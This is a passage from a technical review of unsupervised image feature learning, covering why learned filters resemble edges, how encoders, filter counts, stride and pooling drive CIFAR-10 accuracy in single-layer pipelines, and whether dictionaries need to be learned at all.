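$$\mathrm{E}[s^4]=1+\sin^2 2\varphi$$

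A filter that copies one pixel has $\varphi=0$. It responds with 1 or −1 to every pair, and the formula gives 1. The formula reaches its maximum, 2, at 45 degrees in either direction. The filters at those angles are (0.71, 0.71), which measures the brightness that the pixels share, and (0.71, −0.71), which measures the contrast between them. Each responds with 0 to half the pairs and with 1.41 or −1.41 to the other half. The contrast filter is about the smallest possible edge filter, and it stands out only in the fourth power of its response.

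Bell and Sejnowski describe an edge in a full-size patch as many waves of different frequencies whose phases line up at one place. Variances and correlations depend on the strength of each wave but not on its phase. Olshausen and Field illustrated this with images of cloudy noise that had the same wave strengths as natural photographs but random phases. The principal components of these images looked identical to those of the real photographs. The first few components have an orientation, but it comes from combining a few broad waves and would be there even if the data contained no edges.

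The clearest account of why the learning rule matters so little comes from Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation*. They showed that sparse coding, independent component analysis and several models of how connections between brain cells change all have, for a single unit, the same kind of update:

$$\Delta w\;\propto\;x\,f(w\cdot x)$$

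Each update moves the filter $w$ towards a patch $x$ by an amount proportional to $f(w\cdot x)$, where $w\cdot x$ is the filter's current response and the function $f$ depends on the method. If the filter's length is fixed, these updates move $w$ towards a maximum of the average of $F(w\cdot x)$, where $F$ is the integral of $f$.

Suppose $f$ is zero up to a response of 1 and then rises linearly. In the two-pixel example, the filter that copies one pixel never responds above 1, so its average $F$ is zero. The contrast filter responds with 1.41 to one pair in four, so its average is positive. A different threshold or a smoother curve would change the averages but usually not their order.

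Brito and Gerstner tested this on whitened photographs with five versions of $f$ taken from existing models. For each version, they computed the average $F$ of a random filter, an edge spanning the whole patch and a localised edge. The localised edge had the highest average every time. A single unit could learn a localised edge, so neither a large dictionary nor competition between units is necessary, though competition spreads the filters over different positions and angles.

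Not every learning rule produces edge filters, though about half of all possible functions $f$ should. A linear $f$ only measures variance, which is the same in every direction after whitening. Functions that treat positive and negative responses alike gave localised filters with no orientation. Reversing the sign of a suitable $f$ makes the rule minimise sparseness, and the resulting filters look random.

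Brito and Gerstner do not cover k-means, but the update in its gain-shape version is close in form to the ones they do cover. Each patch counts only towards its best-matching filter, so weak responses contribute nothing, much as they would with a threshold. The distribution of image patches gives a more direct reason why clustering finds edges. Pedersen and Lee, citing earlier studies in *Toward a Full Probability Model of Edges in Natural Images*, report that high-contrast 3-by-3 patches of natural images concentrate around a curved surface of edge shapes. A method that places centroids where patches are dense will therefore put many of them near that surface.

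*Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022) compared a small network trained on inputs with sharp edges with a control, the same network trained on Gaussian inputs that had the same covariance. Localised filters emerged from the inputs with edges, while the Gaussian inputs led to very different filters. Since the correlations were the same in both cases, they alone can't explain why the filters became localised.

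In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) proved that the most popular algorithm for independent component analysis needs on the order of $d^4$ samples to find one non-Gaussian direction hidden in $d$-dimensional artificial data. On real photographs, however, a number of patches proportional to $d^2$ was enough. For a 6-by-6 colour patch, $d^4$ is about 136 million and $d^2$ is under 12,000. The researchers suggest that the structure is easier to find in natural images because these are so far from Gaussian. They list as an open problem finding a model of artificial data from which a learner would acquire filters that are both localised and oriented.

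### First layers trained with labels

Supervised networks learn similar filters in their first layer. Ricci and colleagues followed three deep networks as they learned to classify ImageNet photographs. The kurtosis of the first-layer responses stayed near zero at first, then rose sharply between training steps 1,000 and 10,000. The Gabor shapes formed at the same time in AlexNet, the network whose filters they displayed.

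Similar shapes also appear deeper in some networks. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) examines eight recurring filters from networks that apply each spatial filter to one channel at a time. Most resemble either a smooth blob or the difference between neighbouring regions, the simplest edge filter.

Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, found evidence against the view that edges are what a network needs to recognise objects. They measured the average sensitivity of a first layer's filters to each principal component of the patches, from broad waves to fine ones, and called the result an energy profile. On CIFAR-10, the profiles of networks with different random starting weights had a correlation of 0.99, and those of two different architectures had a correlation of 0.87. Networks trained on randomly assigned labels, which carry no information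 about the objects in the images, still had profiles with a correlation of 0.90 to those of networks trained on the true labels.

For a simplified network without nonlinear steps, they derived the profile from the patches alone. If $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the patches along component $i$, the sensitivity after $t$ training steps of size $\eta$ is

$$e_i\;\propto\;\frac{1-(1-\eta\sigma_i^2)^t}{\sigma_i}$$

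Before whitening, the two-pixel example had standard deviations of 4 for shared brightness and 1 for contrast. With $\eta=0.05$, the network is four times as sensitive to brightness as to contrast after one step. After very many steps, this ratio falls to one quarter, the same as under whitening. Training stops between these two points. Real networks behaved roughly like this, reducing the correlation between responses 10 pixels apart from more than 0.5 to about 0.2.

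Correlations explain nearly all of the energy profile, which is compatible with the control experiment on Gaussian inputs. The profile measures how much of each frequency the layer picks up, and it stays the same if we replace a set of edge filters with rotated mixtures of them, even though the mixtures may look like noise. Correlations between pixels can thus determine the profile, while higher-order structure determines whether the frequencies combine into edges.

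### Other data, other filters

If the data determine the filters, changing the data should change the filters. Olshausen and Field tested this with three sets of artificial images, built from a few randomly chosen pixels, a few gratings (stripes across the whole image), or Gabor patterns. In each case, the algorithm learned the elements used to build the images. When Brito and Gerstner used recorded speech, they obtained filters for short bursts of sound within a narrow band of pitch. When they simulated two eyes pointing at different places, as in a squint, a filter learned to use the input from only one eye.

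In scans of handwritten digits, the sharp local structure consists of pen strokes. By the same reasoning, the filters should look like short pieces of stroke, which a person might well describe as parts of a digit. But the filters would still represent whatever is sparse and common in the collection. A vertical stroke occurs in a 1, a 4 and a 7, so a unit for that stroke would not detect any of those digits by itself.

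Aligned faces are a more favourable case, because an eye covers about the same pixels in every picture. Suppose three kinds of eyes and three kinds of mouths appear in all nine combinations. Six filters, one for each kind of eyes or mouth, can rebuild all nine faces exactly, while six whole-face filters match only six. A learner with a small dictionary therefore does better with parts if it can add filters together. K-means can't, so it learns whole-face templates.

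With nine filters, sparse coding would instead favor whole faces over parts, even though the pictures are the same. Eyes and mouths occupy different pixels, so their patterns are at right angles, and one filter for the blend incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two separate filters, as it did for the texture and the tint in the previous section. The parts must also appear in different combinations. If one kind of eyes always came with one kind of mouth, nothing in the pictures would show where one part ended and the other began. A learner therefore recovers nameable parts in the data only if the parts vary separately and the dictionary has a suitable size.

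### When an edge filter responds without its edge

Calling a unit an edge detector suggests that a strong response means an edge is present. A 3-by-3 filter with −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 in the right responds most strongly to a vertical edge that is dark on the left and light on the right. A second filter, with 1 in the top row, 0 in the middle and −1 at the bottom, responds most strongly to a horizontal edge. The table gives both filters' responses to four patches, with each patch written row by row.

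| Patch | Rows | Vertical filter | Horizontal filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint vertical edge | (−1, 0, 1), (−1, 0, 1), (−1, 0, 1) | 6 | 0 |
| Stronger diagonal edge | (0, 1.5, 1.5), (−1.5, 0, 1.5), (−1.5, −1.5, 0) | 6 | 6 |
| Strong, nearly horizontal edge | (3, 3, 3), (−3, 0, 3), (−3, −3, −3) | 6 | 18 |
| One bright pixel in the corner | (0, 0, 6), (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0) | 6 | 6 |

The vertical filter responds with 6 to a faint vertical edge, to a nearly horizontal edge three times as strong, and to a bright dot, so the response alone can't distinguish them. Raising the threshold makes this worse, because a strong enough edge at the wrong angle would still pass and the faint vertical edge would not.

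Contrast normalisation helps somewhat. If we divide each patch by its standard deviation, as the standard pipeline does, the four responses become 7.3, 4.9, 2.1 and 3.2, with the vertical edge highest. But the standard deviation depends on every pixel in the patch, including those the filter ignores. If we add a light pixel of 2 and a dark pixel of −2 to the middle column of the vertical edge, where the filter has zeros, the response falls from 7.3 to 4.8, just below that of the clean diagonal edge. So even with contrast normalised, a weaker response can mean either a different angle or clutter in the patch.

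The horizontal filter's response distinguishes among the three edges but not between the diagonal edge and the dot. Separating those two requires more filters at other positions and angles. The information about an edge is therefore in the pattern of responses across several units, even when each of those units looks like an edge.

Work on the visual cortex suggests the same conclusion. In recordings reported in *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes*, simple cells responded more strongly as the contrast of their preferred pattern increased. Their sensitivity was the same for natural images and for random stimuli matched in contrast. *Object Boundary Detection in Natural Images May Depend on "Incitatory" Cell-Cell Interactions* tested the standard model of a simple cell, a linear filter with contrast normalisation, on photographs. The model was "a surprisingly poor natural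 boundary detector", but a simple circuit that combined a local population of such cells estimated well whether a boundary was present. Ramachandra and Mel (2013), in *Computing local edge probability in natural scenes*, had also used a population of cells.

### Edge filters and the four tests

Edge filters pass the description test more easily than almost any other kind of unit. An edge filter's weights form a small image, so a person can describe it as "vertical edge, left of centre" without sorting inputs by how strongly they activate it.

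Units do poorly on the detection test when the concept is an object's boundary, as the results on simple cells show. "Vertical edge" is easier to detect because it includes shadows and surface markings as well as boundaries. But a threshold on one unit's response still accepts strong edges at other angles and misses faint ones at the right angle, so the response is better described as a measurement than as a detection.

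The label "vertical edge" may fit the patches that produce a filter's strongest normalised responses, but it fails for weaker responses, which come from a mix of tilted edges, dots and cluttered patches. With contrast normalisation and a simple encoder, the description "how closely the patch matches this pattern of light and dark" holds over the whole range of responses. This description is accurate because it restates the formula, and it doesn't name anything in the scene.

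Comparison with random filters shows fairly clearly that the shapes of the learned filters come from training. In Olshausen and Field's experiment, the responses had a kurtosis of 20 with the learned filters and 7 with random ones under the same sparsity penalty, so training had an effect beyond that of the encoder. Chance is also unlikely to produce an edge. If similarity is measured by the dot product of two filters of length 1, so that identical filters score 1, the closest match to a given edge among 1,600 random filters with 108 entries each would typically score only about 0.3.

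## Why accuracy is high: many filters, dense sampling and pooling

A single edge filter is an unreliable detector even of edges, but a linear classifier that uses only the pooled responses of such filters correctly labels about four out of five small photographs. Coates and colleagues attributed most of this success to the layout of the system and relatively little to the learning algorithm.

### Four learners, one pipeline

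"An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning" tests k-means, a Gaussian mixture, a sparse autoencoder and a sparse restricted Boltzmann machine in the same pipeline, varying four settings. Whitening was on or off, the number of filters ranged from 100 to 1,600, and patches were 6, 8 or 12 pixels wide. The stride, the distance the window moves between patches, was 1, 2, 4 or 8 pixels. In cross-validation on the CIFAR-10 training images, the combination with the best average across the learners was whitening, 1,600 filters, 6-pixel patches and a stride of 1. The final tests used these settings.

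These settings turn a 32-by-32 photograph into 6,400 pooled numbers, as in the frog example. Each response depends on the encoder, and k-means had two. The hard encoder gives 1 to the unit with the nearest centroid and 0 to all the others. The "triangle" encoder is more generous:

$$f_k(x)=\max(0,\;\bar z-z_k),\qquad z_k=\lVert x-D^{(k)}\rVert$$

Here $z_k$ is the distance from the patch to centroid $k$, and $\bar z$ is the average distance to all centroids. If a patch lies at distances 3, 5, 6 and 10 from four centroids, the average is 6 and the responses are 3, 1, 0 and 0. The hard encoder would give 1, 0, 0 and 0. The other three learners had one encoder each.

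The classifier was a linear support vector machine, trained to separate the photographs of each label from the rest by a wide margin, with a penalty to keep the weights small. For ten labels, it had 64,000 weights, fitted to 50,000 labelled photographs. The table gives the test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on NORB, a collection of photographs of toys in different poses and lighting.

| System | CIFAR-10 | NORB |
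|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 37.3% | – |
| K-means, hard encoder | 68.6% | 96.9% |
| Sparse Boltzmann machine | 72.4% | 96.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 73.4% | 96.9% |
| K-means, triangle encoder | 77.9% | 97.0% |
| K-means, triangle encoder, 4,000 filters | 79.6% | 97.2% |
| Best earlier deep network | 78.9% | 97.1% |

The Gaussian mixture is missing because training it with more than 800 components was extremely slow. The deep network in the CIFAR-10 column is a two-layer convolutional deep belief network.

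In 2011, k-means with one layer matched the best deep networks of the time, which was surprising. It scored slightly higher than two-layer networks, but the margins were thin. Its lead on CIFAR-10 was 0.7 points, which could easily be luck, because a score near 79 per cent on the 10,000 test photographs has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Its lead on NORB was under 0.1 points.

The two k-means rows with 1,600 filters differ only in the encoder, and on CIFAR-10 the triangle encoder was 9.3 points more accurate than the hard encoder. That is more than the gap between k-means and the autoencoder, so the table can't show that k-means finds better filters. The classifier also does better with units that are less like concept detectors. Each unit under the hard encoder fires only on its own cluster of patches, which is about as close to a detector as a centroid gets, whereas about half the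 units under the triangle encoder respond to any given patch, so each unit responds to a much wider mix of patches.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the number of labelled photographs. STL-10, another collection with ten classes, has many unlabelled photographs but only 100 labelled ones per class for training. Coates and colleagues shrank the photographs to 32 by 32 pixels and ran the same system, which scored 51.5 per cent, against 31.8 per cent for raw pixels. With 6,400 weights per class and only 1,000 labelled photographs, many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and most of them will fail on new photographs.

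### Many filters

Accuracy generally rose with the number of filters, whichever learner produced them. Whitening was crucial for the two clustering methods. It also helped the Boltzmann machine considerably with 100 filters, but this benefit disappeared with more filters. Its effect on the autoencoder was unclear.

Coates and colleagues explain the benefit of more filters geometrically. Each unit computes a nonlinear projection of the patch, and with enough units, classes that no weighted sum of pixels can separate come closer to being linearly separable.

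The four whitened pairs from the two-pixel example are enough to show this. Suppose the task is to tell the even pairs, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), from the contrasting pairs, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear classifier on the pixels computes $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+c$ and looks at the sign. The two even pairs average to (0, 0), and so do the two contrasting pairs. Both classes therefore have the same average score, $c$, and no choice of weights can make one class positive and the other negative. Now add two units:

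| Pair | $\max(0,x_1-x_2)$ | $\max(0,x_2-x_1)$ | Sum minus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The classifier can now separate the classes by adding the two responses and subtracting 1. Replacing negative values with zero is essential, because the two responses would otherwise always cancel. Neither unit detects "contrast" by itself, because each misses half of the contrasting pairs.

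Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun (2022), in *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable*, generalised this by proving that a wide enough layer of random units can separate any two finite sets of points with no points in common. Each unit $\max(0, w\cdot x+b)$ defines a flat boundary in the input space. Its output grows with an input's distance from the boundary on one side and is zero on the other.

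The proof sorts the points by length. For each point, some boundary has that point on its positive side and all shorter points of the other class on its zero side. A random boundary has this property with a small but positive probability, so a large enough random layer contains a suitable unit for every point. The classifier's weights can then be set one at a time, starting with the shortest point. Each new weight is large enough to give its own point the right sign, and it does not affect the shorter points of the other class because its unit is zero there. Extra units get a weight of zero, so adding units never makes separable classes inseparable.

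For $N$ points in $d$ dimensions, all within a distance $R$ of the origin and with the two classes at least $\delta$ apart, it is enough to have

$$n\ge 8(d-1)\left(\frac{8R^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{d}\log\frac{N}{\eta}$$

units, where $\eta$ is the accepted probability of failure, the random filters have length 1 and the random thresholds $b$ range from $-R$ to $R$. The formula supports the direction of the argument but not the numbers. For a patch of 108 values it requires more than $10^{35}$ units even in the most favourable case, so it can't explain why 1,600 work well. A second bound in the same work replaces the number of dimensions with a measure of how spread out the data are, which suits image patches better.

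Separating the training points is also easier than labelling new photographs. The margin that Ghosal and colleagues guarantee shrinks exponentially with the number of points, and a classifier with such a thin margin would have done little more than memorise its examples. In experiments, more filters also raised accuracy on held-out photographs, but the theorem does not imply this result.

### Dense sampling and pooling

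The stride had a surprisingly large effect on accuracy. With 1,600 filters and 6-pixel patches, increasing the stride from 1 to 2 lowered accuracy by at least 3 points, and increasing it to 4 lowered accuracy by at least 5. The sparse Boltzmann machine at a stride of 2 did about as well as k-means with the hard encoder at a stride of 1, so using the larger stride to save computing time cancelled the benefit of the more sophisticated learner.

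A small stride helps partly because a filter has to line up with an edge to respond strongly to it. For example, if the edge of a ship's mast lies between pixel columns 10 and 11, counting from 0, a 6-pixel-wide filter with its light-dark border in the middle lines up with it when the window starts at column 8. A stride of 2 includes that position. If the ship moves one pixel to the right, the window has to start at column 9, which a stride of 2 skips. Another filter, with its border one column further over, may respond instead, but then the classifier needs suitable weights for both filters. At a stride of 1, the same filter lines up with the edge in either case, and its sum over the quadrant hardly changes. A stride of 8 is worse still, because it leaves gaps between the 6-pixel windows and misses 44 per cent of the photograph.

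The other part is statistical, and it comes from pooling. Boureau, Ponce and LeCun (2010), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Feature Pooling in Visual Recognition*, modelled a unit that is either on or off at each of $P$ positions. It is on with probability $\alpha_1$ in photographs of one class and $\alpha_2$ in photographs of the other. The average over the pool has the mean $\alpha$ and the variance $\alpha(1-\alpha)/P$. More positions leave the two class averages where they are and reduce the scatter around them. The gap between the classes, relative to their scatter, is

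$$\psi=\frac{|\alpha_1-\alpha_2|\sqrt{P}}{\sqrt{\alpha_1(1-\alpha_1)}+\sqrt{\alpha_2(1-\alpha_2)}}$$

Suppose a unit for horizontal edges is on at 12 per cent of the positions in photographs of ships and at 8 per cent in photographs of frogs.

| Stride | Window positions | Positions per quadrant (about) | $\psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 729 | 182 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 196 | 49 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 49 | 12 | 0.23 |
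| 8 | 16 | 4 | 0.13 |

A threshold on this one sum would misclassify about 18 per cent of images when separating ships from frogs at a stride of 1, and about 32 per cent at a stride of 2.

The model overstates the benefit because it treats the positions as independent, an assumption Boureau and colleagues call "clearly false". Two neighbouring 6-by-6 windows share 30 of their 36 pixels, so the second adds little new evidence. But when they varied the number of samples in a pool, accuracy was higher with more samples, as the model predicts. They used 256 units, each a cluster of hand-designed edge descriptors, and averaged each unit's response over the whole image. Cutting the pool from 1,024 samples to 256 lowered accuracy from 32.4 to 28.6 per cent on Caltech-101, a collection of 101 kinds of object, and from 69.8 to 66.3 per cent on a set of 15 kinds of scene.

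Pooling can also take the maximum, which records whether a unit was on anywhere in the region. The maximum would be useless for the horizontal edges, because a unit that is on at 8 or 12 per cent of 182 positions is almost certain to be on somewhere, so the maximum is almost always 1 for both ships and frogs. The maximum does better than the average for a rare unit that is specific to one class. If a unit is on at 1 per cent of positions in one class and 0.01 per cent in the other, the same measure of separation is 1.64 for the maximum and 1.22 for the average.

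A true detector of anchors or frogs' eyes would rarely be active. Coates and colleagues used sum pooling, which favours units that are active often, and slightly more often in one class than in another. Edge units fit that description well.

### Small patches

Patches of 6 pixels did best overall. Patches of 12 pixels did no better than those of 6 or 8, and sometimes worse, even though a 12-pixel patch can contain a wheel or a head and a 6-pixel patch usually can't.

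Coates and colleagues suggest that the space of large patches is too big for a dictionary of this size to cover. Suppose a short edge can have any of 8 angles and lie at any pixel. A 6-pixel patch then allows 288 different edges and a 12-pixel patch allows 1,152, so 1,600 filters could cover either. But anything more like a part of an object needs at least two edges in a particular arrangement, and there are about 41,000 pairs of edges in the small patch and about 660,000 in the large one. Many of the extra filters would be shifted copies of the same edge, which are redundant because the window already slides across the image. A larger window also has fewer positions, 441 instead of 729, which leaves less to pool.

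Bengio and colleagues similarly conjectured that plain k-means did nearly as well as more sophisticated learners only because small patches have few dimensions compared with a whole image. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods* (Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues, 2021) suggests that the effective number of dimensions is even lower. It estimates this number from how quickly the distance to a patch's nearest neighbours grows as more neighbours are included, and finds that it is about 10 per cent of the number of values in the patch, even after whitening. A 6-by-6 colour patch has 108 values, so its effective dimension would be about 11, and 1,600 centroids can cover 11 dimensions far better than 108 dimensions.

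The patch size that gives the highest accuracy therefore leaves a filter little room for anything a person would call an object. In this system, the classifier has to capture larger structure by combining many units across the four quadrants.

### Recognising a ship without a ship detector

An example with three units, four photographs and invented numbers shows how such a combination can work. Each number is a sum over a whole photograph, and the classifier gives each unit a weight of 1.

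| Photograph | Horizontal edges | Vertical edges | Blue patches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship at sea | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Aeroplane in the sky | 5 | 1 | 9 | 15 |
| Truck on a road | 9 | 5 | 1 | 15 |
| Deer in a wood | 2 | 9 | 1 | 12 |

A threshold of 16.5 on the total separates the ship from the other photographs, but no threshold on a single unit can, because each unit has its highest value on some other photograph. Someone who inspected the units one by one would correctly describe them as detecting edges and a colour, but would find none specific to ships, because only the weights represent the ship.

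Real units are less tidy, but there are thousands of them. Suppose each of 400 units is on in 55 per cent of ship photographs and in 45 per cent of the rest, independently of the other units, and that one photograph in ten shows a ship. Any one of these units is nearly worthless as a ship detector, because the chance of a ship rises only from 10 to 12 per cent when it is on. But if we label a photograph "ship" whenever more than 200 of the 400 units are on, we find about 97 per cent of the ships and mislabel about 2 per cent of the other photographs, which gives a precision of about 85 per cent.

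The units of a real dictionary are far from independent, so adding more helps less than it would if they were. This fits the modest rise in accuracy, from 77.9 to 79.6 per cent, when Coates and colleagues went from 1,600 filters to 4,000.

Bengio and colleagues point out that pooling can make a representation distributed. The hard encoder turns on a single unit for each patch, so the code for a patch is not distributed. Once the program adds up the responses over a quadrant, many units have non-zero counts, which gives the photograph a distributed representation. What a unit stands for at one position is therefore a separate question from what its pooled sum contributes to a label.

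### The scores since 2011

More filters and better encoders raised accuracy for a while. *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015) lists 80.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 for one layer of k-means with 4,800 features. Extra layers added little on that dataset, where *Selecting Receptive Fields in Deep Networks*, by Coates and Ng, reported 82.0 per cent with several layers. They helped more on STL-10, where labels are scarce, raising accuracy from 51.5 per cent with a single layer to 60.1 per cent. *Unsupervised feature learning by augmenting single images* (2013) then reported 67.4 per cent on STL-10 with three layers of a convolutional network trained to recognise altered copies of the same picture. By that time the best supervised networks exceeded 90 per cent on CIFAR-10.

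Thiry and colleagues extended the one-layer design with a dictionary of whitened patches cut at random from the training images. They trained a linear classifier on the original photographs and on shifted and mirrored copies, and reached 85.6 per cent with 10,000 patches and 86.9 per cent with 60,000. Using a classifier with a hidden layer instead raised accuracy to 88.5 per cent. In *Minimalistic Unsupervised Representation Learning with the Sparse Manifold Transform*, Chen, Yun and colleagues (2022) added a second linear step that gives similar codes to patches from the same photograph. With a nearest-neighbour classifier they reached 81.1 per cent, or 83.2 per cent when they also used greyscale copies.

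Two deep networks trained without labels reached 90.1 and 91.1 per cent in the comparison by Chen and colleagues. But without colour changes to their training pictures, the same networks reached only 68.3 and 70.2 per cent, below the simple patch system, so depth alone does not explain their lead.

A benchmark score can also overstate how accurate a shallow system will be on new images. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a new CIFAR-10 test set, built to resemble the old one. The accuracy of a patch-based system with 256,000 random features fell from 85.6 per cent on the old set to 73.1 per cent on the new one. A deep residual network's accuracy fell less, from 93.5 to 85.2 per cent.

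*Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching* (Sridharan, Bahroun and Sengupta, 2026) used the original pipeline to test its own one-layer learner on whitened 6-by-6 patches. Accuracy again rose with the number of units and was competitive with that of k-means. Making the responses less sparse blurred the filters and lowered accuracy. The hard encoder's poor results in 2011 therefore show that one active unit per patch is too few, not that sparsity is harmful in general.

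Other recent systems avoid backpropagation, often because their designers want learning rules that a brain could follow, and many score close to the 2011 result even with several layers. *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* (2026) reports 80.1 per cent on CIFAR-10 for a hierarchy trained without labels, 5.7 points below a conventional network with the same number of parameters. *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (2026) reports about 80.7 per cent for three layers trained with labels, and cites nearly the same figure for SCFF, a 2025 method that learns its features without labels.

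Ordinary deep networks are much more accurate than all of these. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a network with 7 billion parameters that learns from images alone. A linear classifier on its frozen features gets 99.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with about 87 per cent for the best result that Thiry and colleagues got with a linear classifier. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the scores are 88.4 and 36.0 per cent. Neither system used labels for its features and both used a linear classifier, so the gap comes from the features.

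*94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) describes a deep network, built for speed, that keeps the whitening step of the old pipeline. Its first layer whitens 2-by-2 image patches. Twelve of the layer's filters are the eigenvectors of the patches' covariance matrix, the other twelve are their negatives, and all of them stay fixed during training. Adding this layer to the baseline more than doubled the training speed, a bigger gain than from any other single feature of the design.

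## Whether the filters need to be learned at all

Coates and colleagues compared complete learners, each with its own encoder, so a high score could come from good filters, a good encoder or both. In *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, Coates and Ng (2011) separated these effects by building dictionaries of filters in nine ways and combining each with several encoders. Two of the dictionaries involved no learning. One consisted of 1,600 patches copied at random from the training images, and the other of random numbers.

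### One patch, several encoders

Coates and Ng scaled every filter to length 1, so that any encoder could use any dictionary. The hard and triangle encoders from the previous section compare distances between the patch and the filters. The soft threshold needs only dot products. With $K$ filters, its responses are

$$f_k(x)=\max(0,\;D^{(k)}\cdot x-\alpha),\qquad f_{k+K}(x)=\max(0,\;-D^{(k)}\cdot x-\alpha)$$

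This is the encoder from the frog example, with a second unit that responds to the opposite pattern added for each filter. This polarity splitting lets the classifier give different weights to light-dark and dark-light edges.

Sparse coding and orthogonal matching pursuit, introduced earlier as ways to learn a dictionary, can also encode inputs using a fixed dictionary. Coates and Ng split the positive and negative coefficients from both methods into separate units, as they do for the soft threshold.

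The table shows these encoders' outputs for the two-pixel patch (2, 1) with three filters. A negative number means the filter's second unit responds. $\beta$ is again the weight of the sparsity penalty.

| Encoder | A = (1, 0) | B = (0.8, 0.6) | C = (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Triangle | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Soft threshold, $\alpha=0.5$ | 1.5 | 1.7 | −0.5 |
| Matching pursuit, one coefficient | 0 | 2.2 | 0 |
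| Matching pursuit, two coefficients | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Sparse coding, $\beta=1$ | 0.39 | 1.39 | 0 |

Filter A matches the patch nearly as well as filter B, so the soft threshold gives them similar responses. Sparse coding gives A a much smaller response because B already accounts for most of the patch.

With two coefficients, matching pursuit activates C on a patch whose second pixel is light, even though a person looking at C's picture would say that it detects a dark second pixel. This happens because B alone makes that pixel too light and C corrects it. A picture of the filter is therefore not enough to tell what a unit detects, which also depends on the encoder.

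### Mixing dictionaries and encoders

For the main experiment, Coates and Ng used CIFAR-10 with the same whitening, patch size, stride and number of filters as in the earlier comparison. They averaged each unit's responses over the four quadrants, which gave the classifier 12,800 numbers per photograph, twice as many as before because of polarity splitting. They kept the filters from the Boltzmann machine and the autoencoder and discarded the rest of each model. The table gives cross-validation accuracy in per cent for seven of the nine dictionaries, with the best settings for each combination.

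| Dictionary | Its usual encoder | Matching pursuit, one coefficient | Sparse coding | Soft threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 70.5 | 65.8 | 74.0 | 73.2 |
| Random patches | 76.0 | 70.1 | 76.6 | 78.1 |
| Sparse Boltzmann machine | 74.1 | 69.5 | 76.7 | 78.3 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.8 | 68.8 | 76.5 | 76.7 |
| Sparse coding | 77.9 | 70.8 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Gain-shape k-means | 71.4 | 71.4 | 78.7 | 78.9 |
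| Matching pursuit, ten coefficients | 75.3 | 70.7 | 79.0 | 79.4 |

With the usual encoders, sparse coding beats gain-shape k-means by 6.5 points, but this advantage comes from the encoder rather than from better filters. When sparse coding does the encoding, the k-means filters score 78.7 per cent, slightly more than sparse coding's own filters.

With k-means filters, changing the encoder changes accuracy by up to 7.5 points. With the soft-threshold encoder, changing the dictionary changes accuracy by at most 2.7 points if the filters come from images, but by 6.2 points if we include random weights. So the finding that the encoder matters more than the dictionary holds only for dictionaries with some image content.

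Random patches with a soft threshold reached 79.1 per cent on the test set, and the threshold was the only thing to tune apart from the classifier. Gain-shape k-means reached 79.4 per cent with the same encoder, and the best learned dictionary of the same size reached 80.1. The gap of 0.3 points could easily be luck on 10,000 test photographs. The gap of one point is less likely to be luck, but it is a small improvement for learning 1,600 filters. Enlarging the k-means dictionary to 6,000 filters helped more, raising its accuracy to 81.5 per cent.

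### Other pictures, and fewer labels

Coates and Ng repeated the comparison on a harder version of NORB, with shifted toys and cluttered backgrounds. With sparse coding as the encoder, random patches reached 95.0 per cent accuracy, better than any earlier published result. Filters learned by k-means reached 94.2 per cent, those learned by sparse coding 94.1, and even random weights 93.8. The soft threshold encoder did slightly worse, with 93.6 per cent for random patches, but it took one hour on 40 processor cores, against more than seven hours for sparse coding.

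The soft threshold did less well on Caltech 101. The inputs there were SIFT descriptors, which use a hand-designed rule to summarise the edge directions in a small region as a list of 128 numbers. The classifier had only 30 labelled pictures per class to learn from.

| Dictionary | Sparse coding encoder | Soft threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 67.2% | 66.6% |
| Random descriptors | 72.6% | 64.3% |
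| Sparse coding | 72.6% | 67.7% |
| Gain-shape k-means | 71.9% | 63.2% |

Descriptors copied at random did as well as learned filters when sparse coding was the encoder. With the soft threshold, filters made of random numbers did better than both copied descriptors and k-means, so the ranking of the dictionaries depends on the encoder. Part of the problem with the soft threshold was that it was constant across inputs. When Coates and Ng adjusted it for each input so that exactly 20 units responded, accuracy with the sparse coding dictionary rose from 67.7 to 70.1 per cent.

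They attribute the remaining gap to the shortage of labels. On CIFAR-10, sparse coding and the soft threshold performed essentially the same with many labelled photographs, but sparse coding was much better with few. On STL-10, where labels are scarce, sparse coding scored 59.0 per cent and the soft threshold 54.9 per cent, using the same k-means dictionary. A likely reason is that sparse coding suppresses overlapping responses, such as A's in the two-pixel example. This leaves the classifier with fewer active numbers to fit, which matters most when it has few examples.

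### Random patches are not random weights

People call both kinds of unlearned dictionary "random", but only random patches have the structure of natural images. A random patch is a randomly chosen piece of a photograph, such as the edge of a wing or the boundary between a truck and the road. Random weights are independent draws from a bell-shaped distribution, and they look like static when displayed as a picture.

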